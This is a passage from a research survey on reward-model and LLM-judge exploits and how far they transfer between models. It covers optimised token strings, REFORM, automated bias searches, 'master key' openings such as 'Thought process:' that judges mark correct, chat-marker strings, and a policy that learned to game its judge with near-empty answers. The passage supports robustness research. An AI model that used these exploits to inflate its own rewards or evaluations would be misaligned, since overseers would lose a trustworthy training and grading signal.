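where $\tau\oplus p$ is the solution with the string added. Gradient methods cannot adjust a choice between separate tokens, so each position $p_i$ starts as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The entropy $H(p_i)$ is large when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one token has all of them. The weight $\lambda$ changes over 1,000 rounds of optimisation so as to force each position towards a single real token.

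Where the string goes depends on how the target combines its step scores. For the two Skywork models, the last step's score is the solution's score, so the string goes at the end. For the Qwen model, the lowest step score is the solution's score. Text placed after a wrong step cannot change that step's score, so the string goes between the question and the solution.

Tiwari and colleagues optimised each string on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, then added it unchanged to eight solutions from the 2025 competition.

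| Target | 2024 solutions, no string | 2024 solutions, 100 tokens | 2025 solutions, no string | 2025 solutions, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

On the smaller Skywork model, the string worked almost as well on new problems as on those used to find it. The region of high scores around it had 2.2 times the volume of the region around a random string, so it was not a fragile optimum. The strings for this model consisted largely of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". These results show transfer only across prompts, because each string was tested only on the model it was optimised for. Eight solutions is a very small sample, but a rise from 0.305 to 0.924 is too large to dismiss.

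Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the Qwen model resists this kind of optimisation, probably because raising one step's score does not help while another step's score is lower. However, the 100-token string left the 2024 solutions with a lower score than they had with no string. Because the optimiser did worse than adding nothing, its failure is poor evidence that the model is robust. The token search alone would have made the Qwen model look the most robust of the three, although ordinary reinforcement learning quickly exploited it with a single empty sentence.

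### Steering a language model with the reward model's score

Edited answers are often garbled, which makes them poor training data. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, which generates fluent answers from scratch. It takes a language model that already tends to write answers of known quality and uses the reward model's scores to steer it towards answers that the reward model gets wrong.

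To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a deliberately misaligned policy, $\pi^-$, which has learned from preference pairs with the labels swapped and so tends to write what annotators rejected. At each position, $\pi^-$ proposes its five most probable next tokens. REFORM adds each one to the answer so far, scores the five unfinished answers and keeps the token $v$ that maximises

$$R_\theta(x,\,y_{<i}\,v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

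where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<i}$ is the text already written. The first term favours a high score and the second, with weight $\alpha$, favours fluent text. The reference judgement enters through the choice of policy, since anything that $\pi^-$ writes is supposed to be bad.

REFORM also searches for the opposite mistake, a good answer that the reward model scores below a rejected one. To find such answers, it uses a policy trained on the correct labels and picks tokens that lower the score. (The paper's formula for this case adds the fluency term while minimising the total, which would favour unlikely tokens. Subtracting the term would match the explanation in the text.) A policy trained against such a reward model learns to avoid these good answers, so they also matter for RLHF, even though they are not strictly exploits.

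In one example, a user wants to cause economic panic through a cyberattack on a bank. Neither of the dataset's two answers refuses. The reward model scored the chosen answer 3.28 and the rejected one 2.08. REFORM then produced a refusal in erratic capitals, telling the user not to attack "Because It is IleaGAl!", and the reward model scored this refusal −1.21.

Once the policies exist, the method takes little compute: a 300-token answer needs 1,500 scores, far fewer than a full beam search. But the scores are less reliable than usual because the reward model was trained on complete answers and REFORM uses it to score unfinished ones. Pathmanathan and Huang rely on earlier evidence that this works well enough in practice.

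The researchers tested REFORM on reward models built from Mistral 7B with two datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless pairs and PKU BeaverTails, both of which deal largely with harmful requests. They used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether each generated answer was still as harmful or harmless as intended. They compared REFORM with simpler methods in which a large language model altered existing answers, either freely or along named attributes. REFORM found more good answers with wrongly low scores than these methods. For bad answers with wrongly high scores, which are the actual exploits, the simpler methods also worked and REFORM's coverage was incomplete. Letting REFORM choose from ten or more tokens instead of five increased its coverage but made the text less readable.

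The main use of these answers is retraining. Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranked with most confidence, generated variants of both answers, and kept the variants that reversed the ranking. Adding these pairs with the right labels enlarged the Helpful-Harmless training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. Reward models trained from scratch on the larger sets lost little ordinary accuracy, which fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on BeaverTails. Fine-tuning the existing BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone left its accuracy at 51.5 per cent, close to chance.

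The retrained models were also more robust on average to four kinds of edits that another language model made to the test answers: padding them, repeating their harmful words, misspelling those words, and putting those words in capitals. They did slightly worse on the capitals. The edits were fixed, with no new search against the retrained models, so these tests do not show whether REFORM would still find as many mistakes in those models.

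### Proposing biases in words

A developer with a few hundred exploits still has to work out what they have in common. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) search for the general description directly. Each candidate is an attribute, written as a short phrase such as "Triple spaces between words". The target is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model on which TOMPA's gibberish outscored GPT-5.

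To test an attribute $A$, a language model rewrites an existing answer so that it has the attribute, changing as little else as possible. This gives a pair of answers, $y_{A=1}$ with the attribute and $y_{A=0}$ without it. Wang and colleagues then average two quantities over many such pairs:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y_{A=1})-R_\theta(x,y_{A=0})\big],\qquad J(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[J(x,y_{A=1},y_{A=0})\big]$$

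$R(A)$ is the average number of points the attribute adds to the reward model's score. $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute, with ties counting as half. An attribute is a bias if it raises the score on average but the judge more often prefers the version without it ($R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$).

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests for the assistant's political opinions. Six open language models answer invented prompts on the topic, and another language model looks for patterns in the answers and their scores. The pipeline inverts the scores shown to this model, so the answers the reward model scored highest appear lowest. It then asks what the low-scoring answers have in common, which encourages the model to name faults. After removing near-duplicates, the pipeline has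 up to 64 starting candidates.

The pipeline then improves the candidates with an evolutionary algorithm. In each round, it estimates $R(A)$ for every candidate, discards some of the lowest, and then uses the judge to estimate $J(A)$ for the rest. It selects 16 of the remaining candidates on or near the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate does at least as well on both measures and better on one. A language model writes four variations of each selected candidate, and the next round begins.

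The ancestry of "Triple spaces between words", from the political opinions topic, shows why the selection uses both measures.

| Round | Attribute | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small spelling mistakes or typos | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words than normal | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

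The line began because one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo. The reward model penalised typos and doubled words, so neither was a bias, and a search that selected on $R(A)$ alone might well have dropped them. They stayed in the population because the judge scored them so low. With a $J(A)$ of zero, "repeated or doubled words" could lose its place on the frontier only to another candidate with a $J(A)$ of zero and a higher $R(A)$. Its variation about spacing then raised the score. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the pipeline could not have found this attribute by looking for patterns in them.

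On new prompts from the same topic, triple spacing added 1.0 to 1.3 points on average, and the judge preferred the spaced version in 2 per cent of pairs. The effect depends strongly on the topic: +2.4 points when users asked the assistant to confirm a conspiracy theory, −2.2 for Python debugging and −3.7 for drafting a workplace email. An exploit set that tested triple spacing only on emails would therefore show the reward model correctly penalising it.

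#### How many candidates held up

The rewriting can introduce error, because a language model may change more than the attribute. During the search, Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini to rewrite answers. For validation, they added new prompts and two rewriters from other companies, and removed by hand any attribute that people would not find undesirable. They tested the remaining 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, once more on unseen prompts. They counted a candidate as confirmed if its effects on both the reward model and the judge were statistically significant for at least two of the three rewriters.

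Ten candidates from five topics passed. One of the seven that failed was using long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos. It added 6.4 points when GPT-5-mini did the rewriting but only 0.3 and 1.0 with the other two rewriters, so most of the apparent bias probably came from other changes that GPT-5-mini made.

The confirmed biases include triple spacing, claims by the assistant that it continuously learns from its interactions, and invented quotations from named officials. Some others are mild, such as brief explanations in brackets, which still won between 26 and 39 per cent of the judge's comparisons.

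The descriptions can also be narrower than the underlying fault. After seeing the invented quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader attribute by hand, the inclusion of specific but subtly false details about a made-up event. It raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points, about twice as much as the quotations did, but the judge preferred the responses with these details in only 16 per cent of pairs.

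Wang and colleagues also compared deep and broad searches, each with 320 candidates in total. One ran for five rounds with four variations per candidate, one ran for three rounds with eight, and one tested all 320 at once. On the six topics where any biases passed validation, the five-round search generally found the most and the strongest, and the single-round search did worst. They ran each version only once because of the cost, so this ordering is suggestive at best. The judge was also expensive enough that they restricted the study to the Skywork-V2 family, so it is unknown how many biases the same search would find in other developers' reward models.

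#### BiasScope and judge models

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to judge models, which read two answers, name the better one and can explain their choice. A second language model, the teacher, starts with seven known biases and rewrites rejected answers to include them. Whenever the judge then prefers the rejected answer, it has to explain its decision and then elaborate on that explanation. The teacher reads these explanations and names further biases that might have caused the mistakes. To validate a new bias, the teacher inserts it into every rejected answer in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers. BiasScope adds the bias to the list if the judge's error rate goes up.

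Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, and adding the biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. Their poster for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists as a main finding that stronger judges yield fewer biases. In the Qwen2.5 family, the count fell from 48 to 27 to 19 as the models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

These counts are not comparable with the ten from Wang and colleagues, because BiasScope's standard of proof is much lower. It accepts any increase in the error rate, however small, so a rewrite with no systematic effect can pass by chance. This is most likely with the weakest judge, which got 48.6 per cent of the original pairs wrong and so was close to guessing. The 6.9-point figure was also measured on the benchmark used to select the biases, which tends to inflate it.

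Another concern is that the rewritten answers were longer. On RewardBench, rewriting raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 per cent. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the error rate was 27.9 per cent. They take the remaining increase as evidence that length is not the main cause, but most of the increase disappeared with the extra text. Cutting an answer short also damages it in other ways, so length may not account for the whole drop.

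Lai and colleagues then turned ten of the biases from the smallest judge into a fixed benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They generated 6,200 rewritten pairs, kept only those that misled a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, with the answers in either order, and had people check the remainder. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer on 74.7 per cent of the final 1,178 pairs, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4 per cent. Biases found on a small open model can mislead a large commercial one. But these figures overstate how often a bias found on one judge works on another, because every pair in the benchmark had already misled Qwen3-32B.

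### What each search produces and what it misses

A successful edit gives the developer one high-scoring text, or at best one string that works on many prompts, but it does not show which feature the reward model overrates. Editing is also limited to exploits that the allowed edits can reach from the starting answer. For example, the token attack on process reward models can only add text, so it could not have found the one-sentence exploit in the Qwen model, which works by leaving out the mathematics.

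REFORM's output is more directly useful, because each answer comes with a label and can go straight into a training set. Some labels are wrong, though, because a misaligned policy sometimes writes a decent answer. Restricting the choice to five likely tokens keeps the text readable but rules out most of the gibberish that TOMPA found. REFORM also picks each token for its immediate effect on the score, so it would be unlikely to find texts like some of TOMPA's, which scored highly only at nearly their full length.

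A bias described in words is the easiest kind of result to check and reuse, since anyone can add triple spaces to new answers and score them with a different reward model. But searching for such descriptions misses faults that the judge shares and faults that are hard to describe or to introduce with a small edit. For example, the search is unlikely ever to produce a particular jumble of programming terms and repeated reserved tokens as a candidate. Wang and colleagues' pipeline produced no candidates on 13 of its 20 topics, although TOMPA fooled the same reward model almost every time.

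## What happens when exploits are tried on another reward model

Once a tester has exploits for one reward model, trying them on a second requires only enough computing to score them. Success rates range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent, depending partly on the kind of model being tested. Most of the reward models discussed so far are scalar models, which output a number directly. Judge models output a verdict as text, such as "YES" or "7". Most evidence of strong transfer comes from judge models, and most evidence of weak transfer from scalar ones.

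A transfer rate also needs a baseline. Any reward model overrates some bad answers, so a tester should compare the transferred exploits with bad answers that nobody optimised.

### Adv-RM's exploits on other scalar models

Bukharin and colleagues tested transfer among the three top-ranked reward models that they had attacked with Adv-RM. They report "some weak transfer between Adv-RM attacks on the Skyworks 27B model" and none between the two Nemotron models. The quoted phrase most naturally means that answers found on the Skywork model sometimes fooled a Nemotron model, but it could also mean the reverse.

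The choice of second reward model further complicates the result. Adv-RM searches for answers that the target scores highly and a second model scores low. In two of the three searches, the second model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which was also one of the three targets. So in two of the six possible transfers between targets, the search had already selected against answers that the receiving model would score highly.

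| Exploit found on | Second model in that search | Tried on | Did the search select for low scores on this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Nemotron 70B | Nemotron 70B | Yes |
| Skywork 27B | Nemotron 70B | Nemotron 340B | No |
| Nemotron 340B | Nemotron 70B | Nemotron 70B | Yes |
| Nemotron 340B | Nemotron 70B | Skywork 27B | No |
| Nemotron 70B | An in-house NVIDIA model | Skywork 27B | No |
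| Nemotron 70B | An in-house NVIDIA model | Nemotron 340B | No |

A rough calculation shows how strong this selection is. Suppose $\lambda=10$ and the two models' scores are only loosely related. Among ordinary answers, $R_1-10R_2$ then has a standard deviation of about 10, so an answer needs a value of about 19.6 to pass Adv-RM's filter. If the target gives an answer a score of 2, the second model must score it below about −1.8, lower than about 96 per cent of ordinary answers, so it has almost no chance of fooling the second model.

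The lack of transfer from the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to the 70-billion-parameter one is therefore largely a result of the method. Transfer from the 70-billion-parameter model to the larger one is a fairer test, although the in-house model may have resembled the larger one, in which case that search would also have filtered out shared faults. The weak transfer involving the Skywork model is more informative if it was to the 340-billion-parameter model, because the search did nothing to prevent such transfer. The experiment shows that Adv-RM's exploits seldom work on other models, but it is much weaker evidence of how many faults the three models share.

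Finding different exploits in separate searches doesn't show that exploits transfer poorly. TOMPA's searches found different exploits on the Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork's reward model, but Zhang and colleagues don't report scoring the texts found on one version with the other, which is needed to learn whether the two share faults.

### Ten rankings of the same one-word answers

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten open scalar reward models without searching for exploits. The models all ranked high on RewardBench and included the Skywork model that Adv-RM attacked. The researchers gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built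 on Google's Gemma 2.

One 2-billion-parameter model gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". Its lowest-scoring tokens included "Hitler", "murderers" and several slurs, but also "pathologist". The rankings differed starkly between models, even those from the same developer. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers should not treat reward models as interchangeable, even when trained for similar purposes.

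The rankings don't measure transfer directly. The question has no correct answer, so a model that ranks "felicity" above "love" has not made a mistake, and one-token answers are unlike most of reward models' training data. The rankings do show that well-regarded models can score unusual inputs very differently, and searches such as TOMPA look for exploits among such inputs. But Christian and colleagues also found that the models shared some faults, such as overvaluing common tokens and giving low scores to words for some identity groups, including "Jews" and "Black people".

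### Readable faults in many scalar models

Liu and colleagues ran eight scalar models on 967 pairs from RewardHackBench, their fixed exploit set. The models' average gold-preference rates ranged from 67.5 to 84.1 per cent, but results on individual fault patterns varied much more.

| Pattern of fault | Lowest gold-preference rate | Highest | Models below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One form of fake or unsupported authority | 33.9% (Skywork-V2, 0.6 billion parameters) | 98.4% (InternLM2, 20 billion) | 2 of 8 |
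| One form of broken legal reasoning | 87.1% (InternLM2, 1.8 billion) | 100% (six models) | 0 of 8 |
| Removing necessary caveats | 21.4% (GRM, 3 billion) | 77.1% (InternLM2, 20 billion) | 2 of 8 |
| One form of answering a different question | 44.8% (RM-Mistral, 7 billion) | 90.3% (Skywork, 8 billion) | 1 of 8 |

The patterns from law, policy and compliance have only about 60 to 70 test pairs each, so a single rate can be off by about 12 points either way. That margin is much too small to explain the gap between 21 and 77 per cent. Models from the same developer also differ. On the fake-authority pattern, Skywork's 3-billion-parameter V2 model preferred the sound answer 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.9 per cent for Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model.

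Only ten of the 104 rates, which cover thirteen patterns on eight models, are below 50 per cent. No pattern misled more than two of the eight models more than half the time. So when one model systematically prefers a fault, most of the others usually penalise it, even when the fault is readable and common in human writing. The rates are still far from perfect. Responses stripped of caveats won at least 22 per cent of comparisons on every model.

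In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar models for biases that earlier researchers had documented. They used three models from Skywork's V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft. All five had biases concerning length, overconfidence and agreement with the user.

To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the model now favoured that answer.

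| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Sides with the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 8 billion | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Endorsing the user's mistake would work as an exploit on all five models, on between a quarter and two-thirds of the questions they otherwise get right. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models share a base model, but one fails this way almost twice as often as the other.

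A preference for overconfident answers was just as widespread. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without this phrase to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer had the phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

Length had opposite effects on DeBERTa and several of the newer models. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues used a wrong answer averaging 184 words, a correct answer averaging 171, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477. DeBERTa could not distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one at similar lengths, but preferred the correct one at a high rate once it was padded. Several of the newer models became more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the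 training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

All five models therefore have a length bias, but no single length exploit works on all of them. Padding a bad answer raises its score on DeBERTa and may lower it on a newer model, where a short wrong answer is the better attack. A fixed test set of only padded answers would make the newer models look free of length bias. Position bias also varied between models. When the answer options appeared in a list, DeBERTa strongly favoured the last one, while each of the newer models consistently favoured at least one position.

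### Short phrases that fool judge models

Transferred attacks on judge models date back at least to *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024), in which Raina, Liusie and Gales searched for a short phrase that would raise a judge's score for any text they attached it to. They built a four-word phrase one word at a time, each time adding whichever word from a 20,000-word vocabulary raised the average score most. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* that Raina and colleagues' phrases also raised scores from judges not used in the search.

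Simpler phrases worked on many more judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers found them when a training run failed. They were training a policy on reasoning problems, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and was supposed to reply YES if the two answers matched. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

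Nearly the same exploit works on a different kind of scorer. Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to give Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model a single sentence, which differs only by the word "Alright" from an opening that fooled the 72-billion-parameter judge. Both scorers, however, come from the Qwen family.

Zhao and colleagues collected ten such "master keys": openings in four languages, three punctuation marks and a single blank space. They submitted each one to a range of judges as a complete answer to questions from five sets. The table gives the false positive rate, the share of these empty answers that a judge marked correct. The peak is the highest rate for any combination of key and question set.

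| Judge | Type | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | General model, prompted | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | General model, prompted | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | General model, prompted | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | General model, prompted | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | Trained to grade | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | General model, prompted | 12.6% | 31.0% |
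| Claude 4 Sonnet | General model, prompted | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | Trained to grade | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 | General model, prompted | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | Trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |

At least one key worked to some extent on every judge in the table, and both Llama models were easier to fool than the Qwen judge on which the trick first appeared. But the judges' averages differ by a factor of more than seventy, and a high peak doesn't mean that most keys work. General-Verifier's peak of 87.0 per cent came from "Thought process:" on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On the same problems, a blank space fooled it half the time, but none of the other eight keys exceeded 6 per cent, so a tester who had chosen only those eight would have thought it nearly immune.

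How often a model accepts an empty answer depends on the questions as well as the phrases. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 28.2 per cent of the empty answers on the AIME problems and 4.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. By contrast, o1 accepted 0.4 per cent on AIME and 17.6 per cent on GSM8K.

Whether a transferred phrase succeeds also depends on the judge's prompt. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge to reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts, the phrases' average success rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent. When they removed the question from the 72-billion-parameter judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, the success rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6 per cent to zero. Scalar reward models have no grading instructions to reword, which is one reason to be cautious about applying these results to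 them.

### Strings that a search found on other judges

Li, Wu and Liu (2025) automated the search for such phrases in *AdvJudge-Zero*. Their method takes the words a judge model rates as most likely to start a solution, extends them to at most seven tokens, and keeps the strings that change the verdict from No to Yes. They ran it on six general-purpose models, then tried the resulting strings, unchanged, on four judges trained specifically for grading.

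On Omni-Judge, at least one transferred string succeeded for 96 to 99.8 per cent of problems in three mathematics sets, and for 49 per cent in a set of mixed subjects. The figure never exceeded 3.8 per cent on General-Verifier and was between 2 and 11 per cent on the other two judges. A problem counts towards these rates if any string in a large pool works on it, so they are much higher than a typical string's success rate. In these tests, the string also replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues instead added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, which is closer to what a policy might write, the average on Omni-Judge was 58.1 per cent.

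The search did far worse when Li and colleagues ran it on Omni-Judge itself. It returned 526 candidates, but 491 of them contained the correct answer, so the judge was right to accept them. Each of the remaining 35 worked on only one problem. In this case the transferred attack was much stronger than the tailored one, because the strings that carried over from other judges mostly imitated the hidden markers that separate the speakers in a chat. Omni-Judge's own predictions almost never include those markers, so the tailored search could not find such strings.

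None of the transferred strings worked on General-Verifier for problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, but an attack that Li and colleagues built from chat markers reached 32 per cent on them. They therefore treat the low transfer rate as a fact about the strings rather than a limit on how vulnerable General-Verifier is.

The two sets of results also conflict. Li and colleagues found that the ten master keys succeeded against Omni-Judge on 0.01 per cent of MATH problems. Zhao and colleagues reported an average of 23.4 per cent for the same judge and problem set, and 49.4 per cent for the blank space alone. Different prompts could explain the gap, since the prompt changed the Qwen judges' results so much. Whatever the cause, a published transfer rate for a judge may not hold when someone else runs the same judge.

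Li and colleagues also ran one of the few tests on a model that outputs a score. They took strings found on a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and tried them on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the same family that grades from 1 to 5. Without the strings, LMUnit gave a 4 or higher to 37.7 per cent of answers that RewardBench lists as rejected. With them, that share averaged 80.9 per cent. This is clear evidence that short, meaningless strings found on a small judge can also work on a much larger reward model, though the test used only one target model and a sample of 100.

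### A preamble trained on one judge

Alazraki and colleagues attacked judges without editing the finished answers. They trained a small language model to write preambles, which are instructions placed before the user's question. A second language model, whose weights stayed fixed, was given the preamble and the question and answered as usual. A judge, Cohere's Command R+, graded each answer from 1 to 10, and reinforcement learning made the preambles that led to higher grades more likely.

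Alazraki and colleagues then had three other judges grade answers to MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The answers came from Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. The table includes Raina and colleagues' phrase, which Alazraki and colleagues appended to Command R7B's ordinary answers.

| Judge | Ordinary answers | With trained preambles | With Raina and colleagues' phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
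| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 7.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 6.06 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 8.94 |

The three new judges raised their grades by 0.31 to 0.49 points, between half and three-quarters of the gain on the judge used in training. Repeated runs varied by less than 0.1, so these gains are not noise. Human experts who did not know which answers came from the attack rated the two groups almost identically, at 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them. On the mathematics and reasoning questions, the attacked answers were correct slightly less often, at 44.2 per cent compared with 45.9. They were laid out more neatly, with reasoning under clear headings, and Alazraki and colleagues suspect that this alone earned the higher grades.

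These answers are milder than most exploits, since people found them no worse than the originals, but the judges mistakenly rated them better. The effect carried over less well to Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, where the preambles added 3.5 points out of 100 with Command R+ as judge and 1.2 with GPT-4.

### Which exploits carry over

The comparison between the preambles and the four-word phrase is the closest here to a controlled one, because the same judges graded the same model's answers to the same questions. The preambles, which produced ordinary readable text, raised all four judges' grades. The phrase, an unnatural string that an automatic filter detected 96 per cent of the time, raised one judge's grades slightly and lowered the other three judges' grades.

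*JevAdvBench* (2026) found a similar split among decision models, a related type of system. The study developed attacks against one model, Jev, then tried the successful ones on eight others without further search. Changes to the context, such as inserting flawed reasoning, were among the strongest attacks on every model. They succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time on Jev and 73 to 91 per cent of the time on five of the eight other models. Changes to wording or structure succeeded less than 13 per cent of the time on all eight.

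Together with the widespread sycophancy and overconfidence that Fein and colleagues measured, this suggests that readable, general biases transfer to more models than strings optimised against one model do. There are exceptions. Chat markers and stray openings are odd strings, but they fooled both Omni-Judge and LMUnit. Padding is readable, but it has opposite effects on different scalar models. Some strings may transfer because the models are related. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) studied language models that grade their own answers and found that attacks built on a small Llama model worked better on a larger Llama model than attacks built on a Qwen model did.

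Part of the pattern also comes from how researchers chose what to test. Fein and colleagues examined length, sycophancy and overconfidence because earlier work had found these biases in many models, so they were likely to turn up again. Adv-RM filtered out answers that a second model scored highly, so its exploits were less likely to work on other models. A fair comparison would take readable and unreadable exploits from the same search on the same model, then test both on other models against the same baseline.

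Few studies have tried optimised exploits from one scalar reward model on another. Adv-RM's test covers only three models, two of them from one company, and the LMUnit test began with a judge rather than a scalar reward model. No published study, even from 2026, appears to search a large group of scalar reward models one by one and then score each model's exploits on all the others. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) has a similar setup, with one reward model guiding a language model's answers and another scoring them. But it tests whether ordinary improvements carry over, and does not check which high-scoring answers are bad.

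## Why exploits carry over only partly

An exploit that always works on one reward model may never work on another, even if the two models share much of their error. Whether it carries over depends on where the errors come from and on what the original search was designed to find.

### Shared and peculiar error

We can write a reward model's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus an error, and divide the error into two parts. One part is shared across models, because many of them learn from the same public preference data or start from the same pretrained language model (the base model), and because human raters have similar habits. If raters tend to choose confident answers, every model trained on their choices will tend to overrate confidence. The other part is specific to each model and comes from differences such as the random seed, the order of the training data, the tokenizer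 and the details of fine-tuning.

A small linear example, with invented numbers, shows what this implies for transfer. Treat every change to an answer as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and suppose that model $i$'s error responds most strongly to changes in the direction

$$e_i = 0.6\,s + 0.8\,u_i$$

where $s$ is the same for all models and $u_i$ belongs to model $i$ alone. The arrows $s, u_1, u_2, \dots$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so $e_i$ also has length 1, because $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$. An attack is an arrow $a$ of length 1 that does not improve the answer. Its gain on model $i$ is the dot product $a\cdot e_i$, which is largest when the two arrows point the same way.

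The best attack on model 1 is therefore $e_1$, which gains 1.0. On model 2, only the shared part has an effect, so the gain is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. If an attack must gain 0.5 to count as a success, this one always succeeds on model 1 and never on model 2, even though more than a third of the gain carries over. The transfer rate can thus be zero even when the models share substantial error, and a tester would notice the shared error only by also reporting the average change in score.

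The gains also depend on what the search maximises:

| The search maximises | Gain on model 1 | Gain on model 2 | Gain on a model outside the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of model 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Score of model 1 minus score of model 2 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.00 |
| Sum of the scores of models 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Sum of the scores of models 1 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

When the search maximises the difference between two models, the shared part cancels. The best attack is $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which succeeds on model 1 and has no effect on a third model. Searches for disagreement therefore find exploits that do not transfer. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, goes further by requiring a minimum score on the target and then minimising the second model's score. With a minimum gain of 0.5, the best attack in the example changes the score by +0.50 on the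 target, −0.63 on the second model and −0.03 on a third.

Searching for answers that several models all overrate has the opposite effect. A search against five models raises each one's score by less, but the exploits it finds also work on a sixth model not used in the search. Someone compiling an exploit set to reuse on future models would do better to optimise against several reward models together than against the difference between two.

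Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the same division for a group of $J$ judges. They write judge $j$'s error as $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all judges and the $u_j$ are independent of it and of one another. The variance of the judges' average error, and the expected disagreement $D$ between them, are then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j)$$

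Judges disagree only because of the errors peculiar to each one, and averaging reduces only those errors. If the shared error has a variance of 0.36 and each judge's peculiar error has a variance of 0.64, as in the example, averaging five judges reduces the variance of the error about as much as averaging two fully independent judges would. No number of these judges does as well as three independent ones.

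Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared part of the error from the judges' scores alone. Adding any quantity that varies between answers to the true quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. Measuring shared error therefore requires an outside judgement of quality, but random mistakes in that judgement look exactly like an error that all the judges share. As a result, a tester who relies on one imperfect outside judge will overestimate how much error the reward models have in common. Using two outside judges removes this bias if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors.

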